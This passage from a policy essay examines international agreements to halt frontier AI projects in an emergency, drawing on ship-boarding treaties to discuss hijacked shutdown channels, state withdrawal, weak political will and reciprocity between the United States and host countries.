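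Halting one project could also help its competitors. The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A three-day halt would use up little of that lead, but governments that wanted a permanent closure would have to deal with the other developers too.

Any channel that can stop a frontier project is a target for criminals, hostile states and perhaps competitors. The damage an attacker could do depends on what the channel connects to. The drafters mention that the United States and China could install switches allowing each to shut off the other's chips permanently, and anyone who stole access to such a switch could do enormous harm. If the channel instead carries requests to an operator, who can call back before cutting the power, the worst an attacker could cause is a false alarm and a restart. This is a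 good reason to rely on people at first, even though hardware would be faster.

States may also sign an agreement and then refuse to comply. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Notice periods help a little. Either side must give a year's notice to end the Belize agreement. But under the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Panama* (2004), Panama may extend boarding rights to third countries and revoke those rights effective the day it gives notice. A host country with that right could withdraw its consent during the emergency. The draft treaty requires a year's notice and makes the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. Few governments would accept those terms for the sake of a shutdown plan.

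An agreement cannot force a government to cut the power at a site it wants to keep running, but it can still bind parties under that government, such as the site's operator. If the operator has promised in its license and lease to obey a shutdown order, it would need an explicit instruction from its government to break that promise, and the lead authority could learn of the instruction at once.

### Little political will

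In 2026 the most common objection to these agreements is that nobody will sign them. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, while China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights. The draft treaty's introduction concedes that the political will for it does not exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that it does.

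A shutdown agreement can be made with one country at a time, which avoids these objections to a global treaty. The United States signed with Liberia less than nine months after launching its ship initiative and with Panama three months later, without Russia or China. The Panama and Marshall Islands agreements also applied provisionally from the day they were signed. An American agreement with the UAE alone would cover the most important planned site abroad, and the UAE already accepts American conditions in return for chips. Agreements with Britain and Norway could follow.

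Reciprocity may be the harder part. The boarding agreements let either side ask, so Panama can request permission to board an American ship. This places little burden on the United States, because few suspicious ships fly its flag. Under a reciprocal shutdown agreement, the United Arab Emirates or Norway could ask the United States to halt a campus in Texas, and American silence would count as consent after two hours. Most of the chips are in the United States, so this rule would affect it more than any other country. American officials would probably insist on a one-way agreement. Hosts that had no say in the order of June 2026 might then ask why they should consent in advance to shutdowns that only the United States can initiate.
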